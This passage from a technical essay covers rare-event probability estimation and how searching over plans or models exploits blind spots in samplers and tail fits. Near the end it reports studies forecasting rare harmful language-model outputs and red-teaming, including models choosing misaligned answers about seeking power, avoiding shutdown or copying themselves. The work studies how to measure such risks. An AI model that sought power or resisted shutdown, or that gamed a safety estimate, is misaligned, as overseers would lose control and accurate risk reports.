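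- **Acceptance rate.** This is the share of altered copies that the algorithm keeps. Engineers often aim for 30% to 50%. A much lower rate suggests that the alterations are too large, and a much higher one that they are too small.

Agreement between repeats, the ancestry count and the acceptance rate can all look good when a route to harm is missing. In Bréhier and colleagues' two-channel experiment, with the horizontal position as the score, a set of 100 successful runs has a 96% chance of including none that went solely through the upper channel, so repeats can easily agree while missing most of the probability. The ancestry count also fails to reveal a missing route if 30 original runs all reached harm through the same channel, and the acceptance rate measures movement only where the surviving runs are.

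### A batch that missed region B

In the two-region example, a typical batch of 10,000 draws includes none from B and gives an estimate of half the true value, but it passes every check.

| Check | Alarm level | Batch with no draw from B | Batch with one draw from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful draws | Below 100 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| Apparent relative error | Above 10% | 1% | 91% |
| Usual effective sample size | Below 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
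| ESS_H | Below 100 | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| Largest-weight share | Above 1% | 0.02% | 91% |
| Pareto k | Above 0.7 | 0 | No stable fit |

A single draw from B triggers the apparent error, ESS_H and the largest-weight share. The usual effective sample size stays at 5,000 because the harmless draws have weights of about 2, far larger than B's weight of 0.05.

A better statistic could not solve the problem. If another plan causes harm only in region A, and both plans are tested with the same proposal and random numbers, the two batches are identical unless a draw lands in B, so any statistic computed from them is the same. The chance that at least one of 10,000 draws lands in B is 9.5%. A check that raises a false alarm on the A-only plan 1% of the time can therefore raise a correct alarm on this plan at most 10.5% of the time.

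The checks would also pass if B held a negligible share of the harm, and they would then be right. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that samplers can often ignore such minor regions at realistic sample sizes. But they present this as a complement to the usual variance criteria for cases where finding every region is infeasible. They caution that leaving regions out risks underestimation, and call for diagnostics to detect when the approach's conditions fail.

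### Logarithmic relative accuracy

Choi and Glynn's alternative to the variance describes how the error changes as the number of draws grows. They consider harm that depends on the average of n random steps, with e^(rn) draws. The logarithmic relative accuracy, or LRA, is the limit of

−(1/n) ln|p̂/p − 1|

as n grows. If its value is δ, the relative error shrinks roughly as e^(−δn). For a tilted sampler, their formula is

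LRA(r) = min[I(x) + ½ max(0, r − I_θ(x))] − min I(x),

where both minima are over harmful averages x. The probability of an average near x is roughly e^(−nI(x)) under the original distribution and e^(−nI_θ(x)) under the proposal. If the draws are too few to reach x, the error includes all the probability there. Once they reach it, that part of the error falls with the square root of the number of draws.

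Their main example is a sampler that aims at one side of a two-sided event, where the other threshold is 1.2 times as far away. In the 100-step random walk, an average above 0.475 or below −0.57 causes harm, and the lower side holds about 0.6% of the harm. The error falls to a similar size to that share by about 150,000 draws, then stays there until the sampler first reaches the lower side, after about 10²⁵ draws. In the two-region example, the error stays at about 50% from the first few draws until about 100,000. In both cases, the apparent relative error keeps falling while the actual error stays level.

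The LRA explains why more draws can leave the error unchanged. But a planner cannot calculate the LRA from a run, because the formula requires the probabilities of all the harmful regions. It is more useful for comparing proposals on a simplified model. For example, Choi and Glynn show that a mixture of proposals has the LRA of its best component at each sample size.

### How selection weakens the checks

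Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate adds a further problem, because low estimates tend to come with low sample variances. For independent draws, the covariance between the average and the sample variance is μ₃/N, where μ₃ is the third central moment of a single contribution. Rare-event contributions are mostly small and occasionally very large, which makes μ₃ positive. The correlation is 0.91 in the one-input example and practically 1 in the two-region example. A plan that is chosen because its batch missed the large weights will usually have a small standard error for the same reason.

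The relative error can still give some warning, because it is the standard error divided by the estimate. With crude Monte Carlo, a low estimate comes from few harmful runs and has a higher apparent relative error. In the one-input example with 540 draws, a batch whose estimate is 20% too low typically has a standard error about 13% too low, so its apparent relative error is 10.8%, slightly above the true 10%. This warning disappears when the rest of the harm is well sampled, as region A is.

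Suppose 1,000 plans each have a harm probability of 1.9 in a million, split equally between A and B, and the planner takes 10,000 draws for each. About 905 batches miss B, so those plans get estimates just below one in a million and pass a harm limit set at that level. If the planner also requires an apparent relative error below 10%, all 905 still pass. The check rejects only the 95 or so plans whose batches reached B, which the harm limit had already rejected.

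A search over plans can also change where the harm is. The next table shows four plans that each have a true harm probability of ten in a million but differ in how much of it lies in region B. The readings are for the 90% of batches that miss B.

| Share of harm in B | Estimate | Apparent relative error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 in a million | 1% | Rejected |
| 50% | 5 in a million | 1% | Rejected |
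| 90% | 1 in a million | 1% | Borderline |
| 95% | 0.5 in a million | 1% | Accepted |

The planner can lower the estimate by making a plan safer or by moving its harm from A to B, and the checks give the same readings in both cases. Requiring plans to pass the checks during the search therefore does not exclude the last plan. It can even steer the search towards plans like it, because a plan whose harm the sampler partly reaches is more likely to have a few large weights and fail the checks.

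### What each check can rule out

A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks, which rule out the least:

1. **At least 100 harmful draws** rules out an estimate based on almost no observed harm.
2. **A low apparent relative error, a high ESS_H or a low largest-weight share** rules out an estimate that depends on a handful of its draws. One of the three is usually enough, since they summarise the same numbers.
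3. **A Pareto k below its alarm level** makes it unlikely that the weights continue to grow smoothly far beyond the largest one drawn. For splitting, the nearest equivalents are a reasonable ancestry count and acceptance rate, which rule out dependence on a few early runs or on near-identical copies.
4. **Agreement between independent repeats** rules out, with 95% confidence, any region with a large effect on the estimate that receives more than about 3/N of the draws, where N is the total over all repeats. With 10,000 draws this covers regions that receive at least one draw in 3,300, and it takes 300,000 to cover region B. For splitting, N is the number of complete repeats, and the limit applies to the share of repeats that reach the region.

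## Plans whose harm falls where the sampler rarely looks

A good proposal or splitting score takes work to design, so a planner often builds one for typical plans and reuses it for the whole search. A plan can then get a low estimate either because it is safe or because its harm comes from a sequence of events that the sampler rarely generates, and the estimate alone doesn't show which.

### Reusing one proposal

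The sampler in the two-region example sends half its draws to region A and one in 100,000 to region B. Suppose a plan has a harm probability of 0.5 in a million from A and 10 in a million from B. With 10,000 draws, 90% of batches miss B and give an estimate of about 0.5 in a million. Draws in B have an importance weight of 1 for this plan, so the sampler finds the harm in B no faster than crude Monte Carlo would.

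Suppose a list of 1,000 plans contains ten like this. The other 990, or 99% of the list, cause harm only through A, each with a probability of two in a million. The sampler estimates those probabilities to within about 1%, so all 990 plans are correctly rejected for exceeding the limit of one in a million. The only plans that pass are about nine of the ten with hidden harm, and each of those is more than ten times over the limit.

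Common random numbers don't solve this. If all the plans share the same 10,000 draws, all ten bad plans pass in 90% of searches and none pass in the rest. Comparing plans by their estimates is enough to cause the problem, even if the planner never looks for weaknesses in the sampler.

A search can also create hidden harm where there was little before. Suppose a plan causes harm by fire if one standard normal input exceeds 4.75, and by flood if a second one does. The planner can move protection from floods to fires, which raises the fire threshold and lowers the flood threshold by the same amount. The sampler's proposal distribution shifts only the fire input, to a mean of 4.75.

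| Protection moved (standard deviations) | Fire harm, which the sampler measures | Flood harm, which it misses | True harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 0.25 | 0.29 in a million | 3.4 in a million | 3.7 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.08 in a million | 10.7 in a million | 10.8 in a million |
| 1 | 0.004 in a million | 88 in a million | 88 in a million |

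Moving half a standard deviation of protection cuts the estimate by a factor of 13 and makes the plan five times as dangerous.

This proposal is much worse at finding floods than the two-region sampler is at finding B. In the third row, about 10% of batches of 10,000 draws contain a flood, but the flood draw usually has a weight of about one in 80,000 and raises the estimate by only 2%. Half of the flood harm occurs when the fire input is below zero, and the proposal produces that combination about once in 90 billion draws. A planner who checks what caused each harmful run, whatever its weight, would at least notice the flood in the 10% of batches that contain one.

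Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a result of this kind for a single normally distributed input that causes harm when it is far enough above or below zero. If the proposal covers only one side, the estimate settles at the probability of harm on that side, and the apparent relative error stays small. This holds when the harm on the missed side starts up to three times as far from zero, including when it starts nearer and the missed side contains most of the harm.

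### Dominating points

Simulation theorists describe separate routes to harm by their dominating points. For standard normal inputs, the first dominating point is the most likely harmful input, the one closest to the origin. Call it *a*, and draw the plane through *a* at right angles to the line from the origin. Every input x on the far side satisfies

a · (x − a) ≥ 0.

If all harmful inputs lie beyond the first plane, *a* is the only dominating point. Otherwise, the next dominating point is the most likely harmful input among the rest. The process continues until every harmful input lies beyond at least one plane. A convex harmful set has one dominating point, and the fire-and-flood example has two. If harm occurs whenever the inputs lie outside a ball around the origin, there are infinitely many.

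The planes matter because they limit the importance weights. For a proposal with its mean shifted to *a*, the weight is

w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) × exp(−a · (x − a)).

Beyond the plane, the second factor is at most 1, so no weight can exceed exp(−|a|²/2). The weights of harmful inputs on the near side have no such limit and can be enormous. The standard advice is therefore to use a mixture of proposals, with one centred on each dominating point. For other light-tailed distributions, exponential tilting replaces the shifted mean.

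### When lesser points can be left out

Bai and colleagues, in their work on variance-based efficiency, question whether a sampler needs all the dominating points. One of their tests is a random walk with ten normally distributed steps, where harm occurs if the running total crosses a threshold. It has ten dominating points, one for each step where the crossing can happen. They took 10,000 draws and used anywhere from one point to all ten. The probability of harm was about 1.2 in a million, and the ten estimates ranged from 1.11 to 1.24 in a million.

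Another test estimated how often a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset misread an image when random noise was added to its 784 pixels. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there were probably many more. Samplers with one, 20 and 40 points gave nearly indistinguishable estimates, which agreed with crude simulation wherever crude simulation could produce an answer.

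These tests are weaker evidence that a region can safely be ignored than they appear, because the samplers left out dominating points without neglecting a region. In the random walk, inputs that the first plane left out accounted for 17% of the harm, but the one-point sampler still sent about 57 of its 10,000 draws there. In the digit test, where the misreading probability was 1.3 in a million, the left-out inputs accounted for 21% of the harm and received about 86 draws. Leaving out points still made the estimates less reliable. In the digit test, the one-point sampler's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, compared with 93% when the sampler used 100 points.

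The results are different when the sampler almost never reaches the other region. Bai and colleagues changed the random walk so that harm could occur on either side. A sampler aimed at one side estimated the probability of harm at 1.17 in a million, while one that covered both estimated it at 2.26 in a million. In a constructed example, a normal input causes harm above 4 or below −4.04, and the sampler is centred on 4. Harm on the lower side is 84% as likely as on the upper, but a draw has only a 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ probability of landing there. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low. Bai and colleagues consider an underestimate like this arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. It is too large for a planner with a fixed limit, because a plan whose probability of harm is 1.8 times the limit would pass.

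### Probabilistic efficiency

The variance of a sampler's estimate can come mostly from draws too rare to appear in any realistic batch, so Bai and colleagues propose judging a sampler by how close its estimate is likely to be to the true value.

Split the harm into a major part with probability p₁ and a minor part with probability p₂, so that p = p₁ + p₂. Let V₁ be the variance of a single draw's contribution from the major part, and q₂ the chance that a draw lands in the minor part. With n draws, the relative error exceeds the following value with a probability of at most ε:

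√(V₁/(n p₁²(ε − n q₂))) + p₂/p.

The chance that at least one draw lands in the minor part is at most n q₂. If none does, the sampler estimates only p₁ and leaves out a share p₂/p of p. The bound is useful when p₂ is a small share of p, the sampler estimates p₁ efficiently, and n q₂ is close to zero.

Bai and colleagues call a sampler strongly probabilistically efficient if its likely relative error goes to zero as the event becomes rarer, using a number of draws that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. It is weakly efficient if the error only stays below 100%. They prove that a mixture over the most likely dominating points, including all that tie for most likely, is strongly efficient when the total number of dominating points is finite. A sampler aimed at one side of the two-sided walk leaves out a tied point, so it is only weakly efficient.

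The proof covers one event, fixed in advance. A search makes the first condition less likely to hold, because it selects plans for a small p₁, regardless of p₂. Suppose p₁ and p₂ vary independently across 1,000 plans. Both are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale and medians of 10 in a million and 0.1 in a million, respectively. The sampler measures p₁ perfectly but provides no information about p₂.

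For a typical plan, leaving out p₂ makes the estimate about 1% too low. The plan with the lowest estimate typically has a p₁ of 0.017 in a million, and adding a typical p₂ makes its true harm probability seven times the estimate. The planner could instead choose by reward among the 125 or so plans with p₁ below one in a million, but p₂ puts about one in eight of those over the limit. These errors occur even when the estimates have no chance error and there is no trade-off between the two kinds of harm.

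The third condition still holds for the chosen plan, but a very small n q₂ now means the planner almost certainly gets no warning. Probabilistic efficiency therefore justifies leaving out minor regions for a given plan, but it justifies searching with such a sampler only if p₂ is small for every plan the search might return. Bai and colleagues note that taking more draws isn't a safe remedy, because their theory requires a moderate number.

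### Splitting scores that favour the wrong route

A reused splitting score can fail in the same way. Glasserman and colleagues' condition is that the levels follow the most likely path to the rare event, and whether they do depends on the plan as well as the score. In their two-queue example, the length of the second queue is a good score while the second server is the bottleneck. A planner might speed up that server to reduce overflows, which can make the first server the bottleneck. The old score then gives an inaccurate estimate for the new plan, though in their tests the error was large only for events much rarer than one in a million.

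Breitung (2019) gives examples with much larger errors at ordinary probabilities in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*. One has two standard normal inputs and causes harm if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first input alone accounts for 99% of the harm. Each input has its own score, and the overall score is the higher of the two. The first input's score rises slowly until the input reaches 3.5 and then steeply. The second's rises steeply until the input reaches 2 and then slowly. The exact probabilities show what happens to the main route:

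| Level | Probability of reaching it | Share that got there through the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 49% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 51% |
| Harm | 32 in a million | 99% |

With 1,000 runs per level, 100 survive the second level, and on average only about one of them is on the main route. If the runs were independent, none would be on it about 39% of the time. When none are, small random changes to the surviving runs will rarely lead back to the route. The final estimate is then about 0.29 in a million, which is 110 times too low and well within a one-in-a-million limit.

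*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that splitting depends on the copies mixing well enough to cover every harmful region. In a later test by Arief and colleagues, with two inputs and two dominating points, adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The probabilities in that test were far smaller than one in a million, as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴ in one case.

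### Propensity overfitting

The closest measured example of a search exploiting such gaps comes from machine learning. A company may want to use logs of which adverts its old system showed, and how users responded, to train a better policy without trying it on users. It can weight each logged result by the new policy's probability of showing that advert, divided by the old system's probability of showing it. These ratios are importance weights, with the old system as the proposal.

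Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, show that training to minimize this estimate can favor policies that avoid the logged actions. If losses are never negative, a policy that avoids all of them has an estimated loss of zero, however badly it would perform. They call this propensity overfitting, where an action's propensity is the old system's probability of choosing it.

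An average weight far from 1 is a warning sign, and the average falls to zero for a policy that avoids all the logged actions. Swaminathan and Joachims divide the estimated loss by the average weight, so moving away from the data no longer improves a policy's estimated loss. In their classification experiments, this correction kept the average weight close to 1 and produced better policies than the usual estimator, whose policies had average weights far from 1.

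Neither the warning nor the correction works when a planner uses one proposal for every plan. The weights then depend only on the random inputs, not on which inputs the plan makes harmful. For the ten plans with hidden harm in region B, the average weight is still about 1, and region B contributes only 10 in a million to it. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary optimisation finds gaps in the data, but harm estimation needs different remedies.

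### Building a proposal for each plan

The most direct remedy is to retune the sampler for every plan. *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) analyses a simple way to do this. The method spreads a first batch of runs evenly over a box of possible inputs and finds the harmful input with the highest probability of occurring. It then draws a second batch from a normal distribution centred on that input.

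They also calculate the effect of centring the proposal on the wrong point. If the harmful set is convex and the proposal's centre is d standard deviations from the dominating point, their upper bound on the average squared contribution of a draw grows by a factor of exp(d²), which is 2.7 for one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three. Two plans can therefore share a proposal safely if their dominating points are close together, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the distance between them grows.

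In a test with two inputs and a circular harmful region, the two-stage method needed roughly half as many runs as uniform sampling. Exploration becomes much harder with more inputs. If the harmful region spans a tenth of each input's range, it fills 1% of the input space with two inputs and one ten-billionth with ten. Finding it with 95% confidence by uniform sampling takes about 300 runs with two inputs and about 30 billion with ten.

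The cross-entropy method can also tune a proposal to each plan, but it can end up sampling mainly from one of several regions where harm occurs. In Arief and colleagues' two-input test, a cross-entropy sampler with one normal distribution consistently estimated about half the true probability, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A version with two normal distributions performed well, but a planner who doesn't know how many routes to harm a plan has would not know to choose two.

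### Mixing over dominating points

A mixture with a component at every dominating point samples the regions that would otherwise be neglected. If a component receives a share α of the draws, the largest possible weight beyond its plane is exp(−|a|²/2)/α. Each extra component leaves fewer draws for the others, so adding many minor points can make the estimate noisier. In the random-walk test, where the probability was about 1.2 in a million, the 95% interval was ±0.07 in a million with three points and ±0.13 in a million with ten.

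Finding the points is usually the harder part. The search in the digit test took a week for one image and one small network, and a planner would have to repeat such a search for each plan. The method also uses integer programming on the network's internal structure, which isn't available for most simulators.

Even a complete set of dominating points can still give a poor estimate when there are many inputs. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the event requires every input to exceed a threshold, and there is only one dominating point. With ten inputs and an event probability of one in a million, a proposal centred on that point needs about 310,000 draws for 10% accuracy.

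### Looking for new routes after the choice

A planner can save effort by looking for missed routes to harm only in the chosen plan. It can do this by searching for the next dominating point, which is the most likely harmful input outside the planes that the sampler already covers. If the planner finds one, it adds a component to the sampler there and estimates the harm again.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. An ordinary optimiser may have missed a harmful input. An exact search could prove that no further harmful input lies within a distance r of the origin, and the remaining probability of harm would then be at most the probability that the inputs fall beyond r. To bring that below one in ten million, r has to be 5.7 standard deviations with two inputs, 7.2 with ten and about 32 with the 784 pixels of the digit test. With 784 pixels, typical noise is already about 28 standard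 deviations from the origin.

This remedy is also weaker when the planner returns to the list after each rejection. Suppose the ten plans with hidden harm all pass the harm limit, and the search finds the hidden route in any one of them 90% of the time. If the planner checks them one by one and accepts the first plan in which the search finds nothing, it has a 65% chance of accepting an unsafe plan.

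### A conservative outer set

Arief and colleagues' Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation) instead estimates the probability of a larger "outer set" that contains every harmful combination of inputs. The method assumes that harm is monotone, meaning that if a combination causes harm, making any of its inputs more extreme cannot prevent it. So if a run is harmless, every less extreme combination is harmless too. With two inputs, each harmless run rules out a rectangle of combinations, and the outer set is everything outside those rectangles.

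The method works as follows:

1. Collect a first batch of runs with any sampler and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups.
3. Adjust the network's cutoff until everything it classifies as harmless lies inside the cleared rectangles.
4. Find the dominating points of the remaining set by integer programming, and estimate its probability with a mixture of proposals.

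The network smooths the boundary, which reduces the number of dominating points. In one case of the two-input test, the rectangles alone produced 64 points, while the network produced two. A poor network loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

The upper bounds held in every test where the true value was known. With two inputs, the network's bounds were up to 100 times tighter than those from the rectangles alone. With five inputs and infinitely many dominating points, the bounds also held, while cross-entropy samplers with 25, 50 and 75 components underestimated the probability. In a ten-step random walk, the bounds, computed from 30,000 draws in total, were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

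Arief and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car following another vehicle, with 15 random inputs that controlled the lead vehicle. They had no true value to compare the estimates with. Cross-entropy with one normal distribution and adaptive splitting both gave lower estimates than methods that used more components, which suggests those two missed some crashes.

This approach suits a search because the outer set contains all the harm for every plan that satisfies the assumption. Choosing a plan by its bound therefore cannot create a neglected region, although the second batch still has chance error. But the bound can be very loose. Suppose harm occurs when the sum of ten standard normal inputs exceeds 15.03, an event with probability one in a million. Even the most informative single harmless run leaves an outer set with a probability of about 50%, so a useful bound requires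 many runs close to the boundary.

Monotonicity is also hard to check. For the driving model, Arief and colleagues plotted pairs of inputs from five of the 15 dimensions, and the crash regions looked monotone in those plots. The assumption would fail for a car that avoids a crash by making an emergency stop when the lead vehicle brakes violently, but reacts too slowly to moderate braking. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee when the assumption fails.

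### Mixing in the original distribution

A simple precaution is to take a share *a* of the draws from the original distribution f and the rest from the proposal q. The new proposal is a f + (1 − a) q, so the importance weight is

w(x) = f(x)/(a f(x) + (1 − a) q(x)) ≤ 1/a.

No weight can exceed 1/a, so the variance is finite. The squared relative error is at most 1/(a n p), so the mixture needs at most about 1/a times as many draws as crude Monte Carlo.

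The mixture also limits how much harm can go unseen. Let u be the original probability of harm by any route that the proposal was not designed to cover. Each draw finds such harm with a probability of at least a u, so the chance of finding none in n draws is at most

(1 − a u)ⁿ ≤ exp(−a n u).

This falls to 5% when a n u is about 3. If no draw finds such harm, the planner can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

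u ≤ 3/(a n).

With 10,000 draws, 10% of them from the original distribution, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 times a one-in-a-million limit. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 30 million draws. Three million of these come from the original distribution, as many as crude Monte Carlo would need to rule out the same amount of harm. Raising the share from the original distribution to 50% reduces the total to six million draws, but three million must still come from that distribution.

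## Plans chosen on extrapolated tail probabilities

Tail extrapolation estimates the probability of rare harm from the scores of ordinary runs, so a search over plans can lower the estimate by changing ordinary outcomes, even if the rare ones stay the same.

### How a search lowers a fitted tail

Suppose a planner fits a normal curve to a plan's scores, and harm begins 4.75 standard deviations above the average. The estimated probability of harm is 1.02 in a million. A second plan has the same average score but a 10% smaller standard deviation, so harm begins 5.28 standard deviations above its average. Its estimated probability of harm is 0.065 in a million, about 16 times lower. Near this threshold, each 1% cut in the standard deviation lowers the estimate by about 21%.

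If the scores are normally distributed, the second plan's lower estimate is justified. The next table gives probabilities per million runs for two cases where it isn't. In one, the scores have the same standard deviation but follow a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. In the other, ordinary scores are normal, but a rare fault causes harm in ten of every million runs regardless of the ordinary variation.

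| Standard deviation of scores | Estimate from normal fit | True harm, Student t | True harm, normal with rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 171 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 75 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014 | 29 | 10 |

With Student t scores, the true harm probability falls as the variation falls, but far more slowly than the estimate does. The estimate is about 170 times too low in the first row and 20,000 times too low in the last. With the rare fault, the estimate falls by a factor of 700 while the true harm probability falls by 9%.

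Taking more runs doesn't correct the normal fit. The sample mean and standard deviation converge to their true values, but a normal curve with those values still gives 1.02 in a million for the first row. The extra runs can still reveal the problem, though. With Student t scores, 30,000 runs include about five harmful ones on average, compared with 0.03 under the normal curve. The rare fault is harder to notice because 74% of batches of that size don't contain one. When a batch does contain one, even a fault six standard deviations out raises the fitted estimate by less than 2%, so the planner has to look at the individual scores to see it.

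A generalized Pareto fit is more flexible, but its estimates are very sensitive to small errors in the shape parameter ξ. Suppose a plan has an exponential tail (ξ = 0) and a true harm probability of one in a million, and the planner fits the curve to the worst 1% of runs. If the planner estimates ξ as 0.1 and gets everything else right, the estimated harm probability is 15 in a million. If the planner instead estimates ξ as −0.1, it is less than one in a trillion. With 10,000 runs, the worst 1% is 100 runs, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1.

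Suppose the plans in the thousand-plan example had exponential tails, and the planner fitted each plan's tail to the worst 100 of its 10,000 runs. The usual large-sample approximation implies that about 50 plans would get an estimated harm probability of exactly zero, because their fitted tails end before harm begins.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of tail extrapolation on AI systems. The researchers wanted to use a few hundred test queries to predict how a language model would behave over tens of thousands. Their method is based on each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. This probability can be slightly above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses.

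Their main forecasting method, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

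The straight line follows from assuming that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. It implies that −ln p for the worst query in n shrinks as a power of n. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold increase in n. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 420 in a million, for 100,000.

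The rival method fits a normal distribution to all m scores. Jones and colleagues call it log-normal because it makes −ln p lognormal. It is the same kind of fit as in the example above and estimates the tail from typical queries.

They compared the two methods on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The main tests measured how likely each of four Claude models, two of them base models, was to give one specific harmful answer. Forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

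| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the typical error is a factor of 50 for the Gumbel-tail method and 250 for the log-normal. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In the third row, moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities lead to enormous underestimates of the number of dangerous queries.

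More data helped only the Gumbel-tail method in the third row. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, its error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The test design may explain part of that rise. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only for behaviour rarer than one query in m, where m is the size of the test set, so larger test sets had rarer targets.

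The results were similar for misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as various kinds of assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten with the Gumbel-tail method and 4.10 with the log-normal. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using repeated sampling and counting any response that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17, although the probabilities in this test were much larger.

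These experiments are good evidence that a curve fitted to the highest scores predicts better than one fitted to all the scores. They cover extrapolation by at most three orders of magnitude, with the test and deployment queries drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test users who adapt their queries to the model.

### Choosing a model or prompt by its forecast

Most of these tests did not use the forecast to make a choice. The exception is an experiment on red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red-teamer with a fixed budget could generate queries with a cheap model or a better, more expensive one, and picked the one with the higher forecast. Over 223 settings, this choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true results differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right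 79% of the time.

The red-teamer wants high elicitation probabilities, so this selection favours overestimates. A developer looking for the safest model would pick the one with the lowest forecast, which favours underestimates. Suppose ten models are equally risky, and each forecast independently has a 34% chance of being too low. The lowest forecast will then be too low 98% of the time. If the errors are also normal on a log scale and as large as in the first row of the table, the lowest forecast will typically be about 160 times too low. Testing every model on the same queries would reduce this bias, provided the same queries are dangerous for all of them.

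A developer who edits a model or prompt in response to the forecast can distort the forecast further, because the Gumbel-tail line is fitted to only ten queries. In the worked example above, the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 420 in a million. Suppose the developer fixes only the ten worst test queries, and the model behaves the same on all others. The line is now fitted to the next ten, whose probabilities are close together, so the fitted tail falls off much faster. The new forecast is about 0.16 in a million, some 2,700 times lower. Real fixes usually carry over to similar queries, so part of the drop would be genuine.

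### Estimates that assume independence

Another way to estimate very small probabilities is to split the harm into several conditions and multiply their probabilities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, is developing estimators that use a neural network's internal structure to do this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it one condition at a time takes about one million samples per condition, or three million in total, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

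The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a plan makes them occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, even though each condition is as rare as before. Even if a shared cause accounts for only one in a thousand occurrences of each condition, all three coincide with a probability of at least one in a billion, a billion times the estimate. A search that lowers the three separate probabilities does not penalize plans with a shared cause.

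*Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, makes a similar point about real inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 in a trillion, but this assumes the properties are independent, and people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. That correlation is a fact about users, so studying the model may not reveal it. According to the critique, ARC accepts this and aims only to learn what the model encodes about such correlations.

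The independence assumption can also fail inside the network. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time treats the answers as independent coin tosses and gives a match probability of 50%.

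More samples do not remove this kind of error. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) tested quadratic logit decomposition on small language models. This method treats two parts of a network's internal state as independent. Wu found that its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, however many samples it used.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy after a search

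ARC aims for an estimator at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. Formally, an estimator given about as much time as N runs of the network must have a squared error no larger than the variance of crude Monte Carlo with N runs. This must hold on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC expects such accuracy only "so long as those questions are not adversarially selected".

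This guarantee is weak for a planner with a one-in-a-million limit. It holds only on average, so it may not hold for the plan a search selects. The accuracy requirement is also easy to meet for rare events. If every plan has a harm probability of one in a million, an estimator that always returns zero meets the requirement for any N below a million. ARC hopes its estimators will be much more accurate than required on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

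ARC does consider selection. If a training process tries many random networks and keeps an unusual one, an estimator that treats the result as typical will be badly wrong. ARC proposes building an explanation of the network alongside training, which gives the estimator a record of how the process selected the network. The estimator has to use this record unchecked, because checking it would multiply the computing time by roughly the size of the network. A planner has the equivalent information about how many plans it compared and why it chose one of them. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction uses some of that information, but it needs a reliable figure for the size of the errors.

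### Training a model to lower the estimate

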